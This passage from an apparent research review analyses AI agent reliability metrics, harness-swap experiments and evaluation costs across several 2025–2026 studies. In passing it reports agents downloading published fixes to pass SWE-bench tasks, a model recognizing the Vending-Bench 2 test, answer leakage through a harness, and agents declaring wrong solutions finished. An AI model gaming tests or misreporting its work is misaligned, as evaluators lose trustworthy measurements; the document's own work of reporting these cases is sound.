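Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open-weight models were given three attempts at each task in each of two harnesses, and completed 23,392 attempts in total. The results below come from the simpler harness.

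The reliability decay curve is meant to plot pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, against task length, but the published curves show pass@1. Average pass@1 fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 59.8 on medium and 50.5 on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1 on very long ones. Scores on short tasks did not predict scores on longer ones well. Llama 3.3 70B passed 74.7 percent of the short tasks and 54.5 percent of the very long ones, while Qwen3 30B passed 75.8 percent and 34.3 percent.

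Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent risk of failure. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a long task as four short ones, so its 75.8 percent success rate on short tasks predicts 33 percent on long ones (0.758⁴). The actual rate was 22.2 percent. But long tasks take people at least 30 minutes and short ones at most five, so a factor of six or more is easier to defend, and a factor of six predicts 19 percent, which is below the actual rate. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 84.8 percent of long tasks, more than the 74.5 percent predicted by a factor of four.

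Human working time is also a poor measure of length for an agent. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes took only four to eight tool calls. The longer tasks may also be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1 percent of attempts on short tasks and 25 percent on very long ones, and failures that early are hard to attribute to mistakes accumulating over a long run.

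Khanal and colleagues use a graceful degradation score to compare agents that fail. The score adds up the weights of the subtasks an agent completed. In a task about a slow database query, finding the cause is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. The average score fell from 0.90 in the shortest class of tasks to 0.44 in the longest for software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. The kind of work therefore mattered at least as much as its nominal length.

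The variance amplification factor divides the variance of pass@1 on the two longer task classes by its variance on the two shorter ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how much task length increases run-to-run variation, but they calculate the variance across tasks. An agent that passed the same 83 percent of long tasks on every run and failed the rest would have no run-to-run variation but would still have a high variance by this measure.

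The factor mostly restates the pass rates. Dividing p(1 − p) for the longer tasks by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones, where p is the pass rate, comes close to the published factors:

| Model | Passed, shorter tasks | Passed, longer tasks | Published factor | Ratio of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
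| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Khanal and colleagues give doubtful advice when they call a high factor a sign of capability and tell companies to look for one. A strong model gets a high factor because it passes nearly all the short tasks but fails some of the long ones. If it improved until it passed 93 percent of both, its factor would drop to about 1.

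The meltdown onset point is meant to mark when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent's last five tool calls are spread over different tools. The entropy must be above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier. Five calls that use three different tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, and five calls that use four have 1.92, so in practice the agent meets the first condition when it uses four or more different tools in five calls.

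By this test, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19 percent of its attempts at very long tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13 percent, while the six weakest models never did. Khanal and colleagues infer that stronger models melt down more often because they try more ambitious strategies. But the pattern is not consistent even among the strong models. Kimi K2.5 matched DeepSeek V3's pass@1 on very long tasks and melted down in only 4 percent of attempts. The test may also flag an agent that is working well, such as one that reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes a result.

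The measure also misses much of what people would call a meltdown. An agent that repeats one tool call forever has an entropy of zero, and so does one that stops calling tools, as o3-mini did for 1,300 messages in Vending-Bench. A better test of the measure would be to check whether flagged attempts fail more often than unflagged attempts by the same model at the same tasks.

### Consistency in newer models

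*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), covers more recent systems. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest of which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of the 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The temperature was zero wherever the developer let users set it.

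Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts end the same way, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), it measures the chance variation within tasks, rescaled so that less variation gives a higher score. With five attempts, the score slightly overstates an agent's consistency. An agent with a one-half probability of passing each task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

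Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Their explanation is that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways. Low pass rates may account for part of this pattern. An agent that passes 10 percent of tasks cannot have a true outcome consistency below 0.64, because it must fail most of them nearly every time, while an agent that passes half can score anything from 0 to 1. Comparing models with similar pass rates would be more informative.

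The study also measures how much time, money and computation vary between attempts at the same task. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation by the mean. It then averages these ratios over resources and converts the average x into a score of e^(−x), so an average of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.61. Token and compute use varied widely, particularly on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable on harder questions. A company could therefore have trouble budgeting even for an agent that nearly always succeeds.

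### Does variance grow with length?

Bjarnason and colleagues argue that longer tasks amplify variance because a small early difference has more steps to spread over. They infer this from how attempts diverge, and did not compare the variance of short and long tasks.

The variance of a pass-or-fail score should rise and then fall as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, and can't repair mistakes, completes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. The variance of one attempt is 0.09 for the 10-step task, 0.25 for the 69-step task and under 0.01 for the 500-step task, where results are consistent because the agent almost always fails.

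Mittal's results fit this pattern. In one test, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, calling a tool to reveal each link. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded every time on chains of 2 links, 67 percent of the time on chains of 8, and never on chains of 16. The variance of a single result was therefore 0, 0.22 and 0, respectively. The rates appear to come from only 15 attempts each. Stronger models would presumably reach the same point on longer chains.

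Difficulty doesn't have a uniform effect either. Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency on GAIA usually rose or fell steadily as the questions became harder, depending on the model. They had expected the medium questions to give the least consistent results. Consistency will be lowest on the hardest questions for a model that occasionally solves them, and highest for a model that never does.

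Long-horizon benchmarks also tend to have wide error bars because they contain few tasks. An earlier version of Google's *Android Bench*, a test of Android programming, had 100 tasks, and its top model scored 84.5 percent with an interval from 79.9 to 88.8. Version 2.0 has 30 tasks that each cost roughly nine times as much, and GPT-6 Astra scores 28.0 percent in Google's *Leaderboard Archive*, with an interval from 13.3 to 42.0. The new interval is about three times as wide. Fewer tasks and a score nearer 50 percent would alone make it more than twice as wide, so the greater length of the tasks can explain little of the change.

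Unlike a pass rate, a bank balance has no upper limit to restrict how far apart results can get, so the gap between lucky and unlucky runs could keep widening all year. Andon Labs could check this by using the daily balances of individual runs to calculate the spread after one, six and twelve months for the same agent in the same business.

### Errors that every run shares

Repeated runs measure how much a score varies when the experimenter changes nothing. They can't reveal an error that pushes every run in the same direction. 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2, which could cause this kind of error. If the model recalls the published paper in every simulated year and orders too cautiously each time, its average score will stay low no matter how many runs it completes.

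The order of the tasks can have a similar effect. In a trial before their main study, Khanal and colleagues ran three models through free accounts with daily limits. All three accounts reached their limits after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated the models' pass@1 by up to 15 percent. Repeating the trial in the same order would have produced the same inflated scores. The researchers switched to paid access for the main study.

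Mistakes in an answer key also repeat from run to run. If the key lists the wrong refund, an agent that gives the right one in all five runs will fail all five and look perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Models across the board were more accurate on the corrected set than on the full one, but their consistency did not reliably improve.

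Repeating runs can at least help people find mistakes in a benchmark's tasks, and Yao and colleagues did this with τ-bench's shopping tasks. If an agent fails a task every time, the task may be too hard for it or may have a wrong answer key, and someone has to read the task to find out which.

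## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

In a harness swap, the model, the tasks and the grader stay the same and only the software around the model changes. If the score changes by more than it varies between repeated runs, the harness made a difference. In published swaps, the gap between two harnesses ranges from too small to tell from chance to nearly 30 points.

### What a harness controls

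A poor choice about tools, context, retries or stopping can make a capable model fail.

The harness determines which tools the model can use. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding harness, provides only a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for searching and editing files. Extra tools can make an agent less successful. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case from the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. However, strong models can often work around a missing tool. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, and the number of repairs Claude Opus 5 passed, out of 45 hard software repairs, changed by at most one.

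The harness also selects what the model can see, because a long task produces more text than fits in the model's context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a window of only 20,480 tokens. One version sent the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 tasks, compared with 43 for the first. With a wide window, the two versions solved about the same number of tasks, so the benefit depends on the size of the window.

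Harnesses differ in whether they give the model another chance when something goes wrong. Most model providers cap the length of a single response, and a model that reasons at length can hit the cap before acting. Claude Code then asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way, and all but one failed.

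Finally, scores can depend on how timeouts are graded. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) cancelled any attempt that ran for more than 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. Of 81 cancelled attempts, 22 had already produced a correct solution. Under the original plan, every timeout would have counted as a failure, including these 22.

### Large differences between harnesses

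The best-supported large gap comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, because it rests on ten runs per combination. At its suggested temperature, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the nano-agent harness and 34.9 percent with R2E-Gym. Its worst nano-agent run scored almost 25 points higher than its best R2E-Gym run, so chance cannot explain the gap.

R2E-Gym, the fuller of the two harnesses, does not lower every model's score. At temperature zero, all ten of Qwen3-32B's runs in R2E-Gym scored higher than any of its runs in nano-agent. Devstral-2 could solve many more tasks in R2E-Gym than its average there suggests. With five attempts per task at temperature zero, it solved about 60 percent of them at least once, close to its single-attempt score in nano-agent. R2E-Gym made Devstral-2 unreliable, but the two harnesses differ in too many ways for the comparison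 to show why.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model acts as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

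On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Starace's headline figure is 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but it excludes attempts that a software defect interrupted. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The 14-point figure probably understates the advantage of the two more elaborate harnesses, because the defect mostly affected them. The 28-point figure could overstate it if the defect occurred more often on difficult questions.

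The design also makes it hard to attribute the improvement to planning. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so a comparison with ReAct changes both the tools and the way the model works. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, and a harness that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans for itself.

Small gaps between the best and worst scores need particular caution, because the gap can never be negative and will usually be above zero even when three harnesses are equally good. Suppose the average chance variation within a question, mean[p(1 − p)], is 0.10. With 53 questions and three attempts at each, the standard error of each harness's score is then 2.5 points. The expected gap between the best and worst of three equally good harnesses is 1.69 times that, or 4.2 points, which is close to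 GPT-5.5's 4-point gap on the 53 easier questions.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) has broader coverage but fewer repeats. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 attempts. To work with HAL, a harness needs only one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL supplies the machines, records every call to the model and passes the answer to the benchmark's own grader. This makes it fairly easy to try several models in one harness or several harnesses on one benchmark. Most combinations were run only once because of the cost.

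Most of HAL's harnesses were specialists built for one benchmark, but its team also wrote a generalist harness that used the same tools and prompts for every task. The specialist harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of the coding benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites HAL results in which GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent on the coding subset when it moved to the generalist harness, a loss of 17 tasks and far more than a rerun would normally produce.

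Online Mind2Web tests agents on everyday tasks on live websites. Claude models did better on it in the BrowserUse harness, which automates a browser, while OpenAI models did better in the SeeAct harness, which works from screenshots. Ranking models in only one of these harnesses would therefore have favored one company.

A harness can also raise a score by leaking answers to the model. HAL's team first ran τ-bench's airline tasks in a harness from the benchmark's repository that showed the model a few worked examples. An automated review of the logs found that these examples included tasks from the benchmark, and the team discarded the results. Without that review, anyone comparing this harness with the generalist one would have mistaken the effect of leaked answers for good harness design.

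### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

HAL's results on CORE-Bench changed sharply in late 2025. Its standard harness was CORE-Agent, which gives the model specific instructions for reproducing papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent, below the older Claude Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78 percent. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, confirmed the result and gave figures for three other models. The table shows these figures converted to tasks passed out of 45.

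| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | +16 |

Each figure comes from one run, so Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could well be luck, though a net gain of 16 is too large to be. The gains for the two Sonnet models may be slightly understated, because their CORE-Agent scores come from runs at high reasoning effort, according to HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Both models scored lower in CORE-Agent at the ordinary setting.

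Opus 4.5's score later rose from 78 to 95 percent because HAL's team corrected the grading. Carlini had found errors in it, and the team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected, and dropped one task that nobody could reproduce any longer. Only the earlier increase from 42 to 78 percent shows the effect of the harness, since both of those scores use the old grading.

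Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. HAL's generalist harness, which has no instructions written for CORE-Bench, provides a weak test of the second explanation. Opus 4.5 scored only 33 percent in it, according to HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, so removing the special instructions was not enough for the model to perform well. But the generalist harness uses the same software library as CORE-Agent, and a weakness in that library could have lowered both scores.

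The episode undermined the assumption behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) that any reasonable harness would serve all models about equally well. Kapoor wrote that this might no longer hold and that the team was considering different harnesses for different models. According to HAL's website, the team has since paused adding new models.

### Small differences between production harnesses

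Most harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han, at Shandong University, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, as a control, repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Four of the models also attempted 447 other tasks from the same benchmark. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 percent of their attempts.

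The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each agent passed. Cells with several numbers list the results of repeats of the same run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21 and 23 |
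| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43) and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |

No harness is best for every model, and the harnesses' average scores across the seven models differ by at most 1.5 points. But with only 45 tasks, a statistical test would detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time.

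On the larger set of tasks, Liu and Han used a stricter criterion, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there isn't one. They calculated a 90 percent confidence interval for each gap and checked whether the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, which would rule out a larger gap in either direction. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent met this criterion with all four models, even though Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. Their average difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

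Running the evaluation twice also prevented a false discovery. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. A researcher with only the second run would probably have published a harness effect, but the gap averaged over both runs was 1.8 points and not significant.

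Liu and Han also counted flips, meaning tasks that an agent passes in one run and fails in the other. On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped 13 percent of outcomes at the median, and so did a harness swap. Changing the model flipped 26 percent. The way flips arise shows how much this result can establish. If task i has success probability p_A in one harness and p_B in the other, a swap flips it with probability p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). Subtracting the average flip rate of reruns in the two harnesses leaves

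extra flips from a swap = mean[(p_A − p_B)²]

If a harness cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 on a tenth of the tasks, the flip rate would rise by 6.4 points. If it lowered the chance of success by 5 points on every task, the flip rate would rise by only a quarter of a point. Equal flip rates are therefore good evidence that these harnesses do not suit very different sets of tasks. They are almost no help in detecting a small advantage across all tasks, for which the confidence intervals are better evidence.

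One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Part of this gap is probably because OpenCode does not continue after a response hits the length cap. When Liu and Han raised the cap on 73 affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, an increase just short of statistical significance. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, where OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Luck may have exaggerated that lead, since it was the largest of 21 gaps on the hard set and the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

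Cost varied more than success across harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Before the model does anything, Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a harness with a short initial prompt can still be expensive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and every step resends the growing history. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs were within 10 percent of one another.

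In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran each of two models once in each of three open-source harnesses, on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Failures also differed by harness. Agents in OpenHands sometimes submitted a wrong solution as finished, which never happened in Goose or OpenCode, and agents in OpenCode ran out of time more often.

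The factor of 40 is doubtful. The figures for Qwen 3.6 Plus work out at about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode and about 750 for Goose, which is very little for a harness that loads a list of the project's files into the prompt and resends the history at each turn. Goose reports only a total, whereas the figures for the other two harnesses explicitly include text that the provider had cached, and Vats and Golev accept that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. The first version of Arjmandi's study contained an error of this sort, which was later corrected. Some harnesses include cached text in their count of input tokens and others don't, but the study treated them all alike and so overstated the cost of one harness five- to eightfold in some comparisons.

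Arjmandi tested whether a model does better in the harness its developer sells. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in a neutral harness, deepagents, on 80 private programming tasks. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. For Opus, the confidence interval reaches 10 points in one direction and 7.5 in the other, so either harness could still have a moderate advantage. The Belgian research institute imec likewise concludes, in *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, that the choice among popular harnesses has little effect on how many coding tasks an agent solves but can double the cost of each one, from $0.35 to $0.70.

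### Why the results conflict

Small samples explain some of the disagreement. Many comparisons use about 50 tasks and one run per combination, so an 8-point gap may disappear on a second run. But chance is very unlikely to explain Devstral-2's 29-point gap over ten runs each, or a net gain of 16 tasks out of 45.

The choice of harnesses probably matters more. The studies with small effects mostly compare products that many developers use and maintain. In the studies with large effects, at least one harness tends to be a research tool, a general-purpose harness that nobody tuned for the task, or one with an artificial handicap, such as Lewis's tiny context window. A faulty connection between harness and benchmark can also produce a large effect. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Comparing a sound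 harness with a broken one will show a large effect, which helps whoever has to fix the broken one but reveals little about the choice between two sound ones.

A harness doesn't need to be elaborate to be sound. nano-agent and mini-SWE-agent are both minimal, and both did well with strong models.

Training a model in one harness can also make it score lower in others, though the evidence is mixed. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, scored only 3 points lower in nano-agent at its suggested temperature, and about a point higher at temperature zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had no clear lead in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 had none in Anthropic's developer kit, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than elsewhere. These results make it less likely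 that tuning for Claude Code alone explains Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench. That jump was relative to CORE-Agent, an older research harness, rather than another current product.

An experiment by Naresh Jain, described in the blog post *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), fits another common idea, that strong models need less help. Jain had two OpenAI models each build the same web service ten times with a plain agent and ten times with an added layer of specifications and automatic checks. He used a separate set of 178 tests to determine whether each attempt passed. GPT-6 Sol passed all ten times either way, but used 10.5 times as many tokens with the extra layer. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed three times without the layer and ten times with it. With the layer, Luna cost an average of $0.27 per success, compared with $0.41 for Sol without it.

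Luna's improvement is statistically solid even with ten attempts per condition, but its cause is less clear. The added layer gave the model information as well as feedback, because it included worked examples of how the service should respond to failures. Several of Luna's mistakes without the layer were wrong responses to failures. The experiment also covers only one task, and ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69 percent.

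Other evidence fits the idea less well. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, in five coding harnesses and found scores from 47.9 to 64.1 percent. The paper explains this by distinguishing the best result a harness makes possible from what a given model loses through its own poor decisions. That loss grows with the number of decisions the harness leaves to the model, so a weak model may do better in a harness that leaves it fewer. Starace had predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps, but the data did not support this. On the harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured harnesses than Anthropic's smaller models did, once interrupted attempts were excluded. On CORE-Bench, the newest model gained the most.

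How much a harness changes a score may depend less on the model's overall strength than on how hard the task is for that model. Sol scored ten out of ten, so a better harness could not raise its score, and a model that solves almost nothing has little to gain from one. A harness can change a score most when the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

The type of task could reverse the harness's effect. In Arjmandi's study, Opus 4.8 did 9 points worse in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 24 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. These differences nearly cancel in the overall average. The pattern needs to be tested on new data, because Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and 24 of the 80 tasks were included because the two companies' agents had disagreed on them.

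### From coding to office work

Most of these experiments use programming tasks, where the agent works through text and can run tests to check its work. Office work involves websites, chat messages and documents, and often has no tests the agent can run.

Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks. The results rule out a gap of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. An agent can do both kinds of task by writing code, and the experiments used only one model.

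TheAgentCompany has the most direct comparison in a simulated workplace. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o fully completed 8.6 percent of the tasks in OpenHands and 4.0 percent in OWL, a harness that coordinates several agents. The difference is only 8 tasks out of 175 (15 against 7), and it is statistically significant by McNemar's test only if the OWL agent passed at most two tasks that the OpenHands agent failed. GPT-4o is also an old model that failed nearly all the tasks in both harnesses, so these scores are a poor guide to how much a harness matters for current agents.

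Changing the harness may have larger effects in office settings, because a harness that turns a web page into text gives the model different information from one that sends a screenshot, while a command line looks much the same in every harness. Examples include the welcome message that blocked OpenHands agents on TheAgentCompany's file-sharing site and HAL's results on live websites, where the better harness depended on the model's developer.

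In a long simulation like the original Vending-Bench, how the harness trims the agent's history and stores notes could greatly affect the final balance. The benchmark's 30,000-token window is closer to Lewis's cramped window than to the conditions in which Liu and Han found small differences. A direct test would run one model through the same simulated year several times with each of two memory systems.

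### One harness, the best harness, or named pairs

Researchers have proposed three ways to make scores comparable when harnesses differ. The simplest is to run every model in the same harness. This removes the largest known difference between leaderboard entries, so a developer can't rank higher through better software alone, and it costs no more than an ordinary evaluation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts this design as valid and notes that Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models.

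A ranking of models tested in one harness may hold only in that harness. Claude Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by four tasks in CORE-Agent but lost to it by 16 in Claude Code. A reader who wanted to know which model could reproduce more papers would have got the wrong answer from CORE-Agent. A fixed harness can also become outdated, because instructions that helped one generation of models may not help the next.

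A second approach gives each model the best harness available. This better reflects what the model can do at its best and how a company would use it after choosing it. It is also the natural choice when testing for dangerous abilities, since a poor harness could hide them.

But evaluators rarely put the same effort into finding the best harness for every model. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, spent two to three weeks of engineering time on harnesses for two of the models in its study of task length and much less on the rest. Companies that make both models and harnesses can tune them together, which puts outside developers at a disadvantage. Picking the highest score can also inflate results through luck. A 13 percent flip rate on 45 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 points between runs. An evaluator who tries three equally good harnesses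 once each and keeps the best score will overstate the model's true average by about 3 points.

The third proposal is to report each score for a named pair of model and harness, rather than for the model alone. Vats and Golev argue for this, with token use and waiting time reported alongside the success rate. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, similarly recommends that evaluators treat an agent as a composite system and measure its parts. Companies deploy a model and harness together, and reporting scores this way doesn't require assuming that one harness is fair to every model.

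Naming the model and harness does not explain why two scores differ. Snorkel AI's code quality leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra twice in OpenAI's Codex harness. By the same measure, it passed 31.6 percent of checkpoints in one row and 29.1 percent in the other. The rows differ in both effort setting and Codex version, so either could be responsible, or neither. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses get more than two updates a day, so a published model and harness pair may soon be out of date.

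A study has to run several models in several harnesses to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes dividing the variance in scores into a part due to models, a part due to harnesses and an interaction, which measures how much the best harness depends on the model. It predicts that for leading models on long tasks, the harness and the interaction will together account for more of the variance than the model. As evidence, it cites that six leading models spanned only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved to Claude Code.

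That comparison depends on which models and harnesses it includes. For example, six top-scoring models will have similar scores. Liu and Han cite opposite results from Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 across twelve models. Both sets of figures come mostly from single runs, so part of each spread is noise. Subtracting that noise would require at least one rerun of each model-harness combination.

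Running every model in several harnesses is affordable on short coding tasks but expensive on long simulations. Testing seven models in three harnesses, with two runs each, takes 42 runs. On Vending-Bench 2, these would cost about $34,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $810 per simulated year. A cheaper design would run every model in a common harness and add a second harness, with reruns, only for models whose scores are so close that the choice of harness could change their ranking.

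## Records of cost and time, and tests of resource limits

The price of an attempt limits how often researchers can repeat runs or swap harnesses. Few evaluators publish that price, and those who do use different units.

### What evaluators have spent

Kapoor and colleagues kept the fullest record of cost and time, for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives costs for its hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). METR says how long its evaluations take in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but not what they cost. *The Agent Board* (2026), a paper on software for coordinating agents, cites figures for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a set of 46 command-line tasks.

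| Evaluation | Year | Unit | Cost | Tokens and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, nine benchmarks | 2025 | 21,730 attempts | about $40,000 | over 2.5 billion tokens |
| TheAgentCompany, strongest agent | 2025 | one run of 175 tasks | about $735 | not given |
| Vending-Bench | 2025 | one run | not given | about 25 million tokens, 5 to 10 hours |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 2026 | one run | $810 with GPT-6 Astra | 60 to 100 million tokens for an average model |
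| AISI hacking tasks | 2026 | one attempt | $10 on average, under $60 at most | up to 50 million tokens |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 2026 | one attempt | not given | 9.8 million tokens, 89 minutes |
| METR's software tasks | 2026 | about 1,000 attempts | not given | at least one to two weeks |

An average HAL attempt used about 115,000 tokens and cost $1.84. An attempt at Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses about 85 times as many tokens, and a run of the first Vending-Bench used more than 200 times as many. Andon Labs describes the 60 to 100 million tokens for Vending-Bench 2 as output, meaning text the model writes. That would be more than 16,000 tokens per message, so the count may also include history that the harness resends. Vending-Bench 2 uses roughly 2.4 to 4 times as many tokens as the first version if the count includes that history, and an even larger multiple if it doesn't.

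Costs vary widely around the average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the costs of 242 HAL runs, which totaled about $46,000. The median GAIA run cost $140, and the most expensive cost $2,829. On HAL's 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else they ran. Cost therefore affects which scores exist, and scores are most likely to be missing for the most expensive models.

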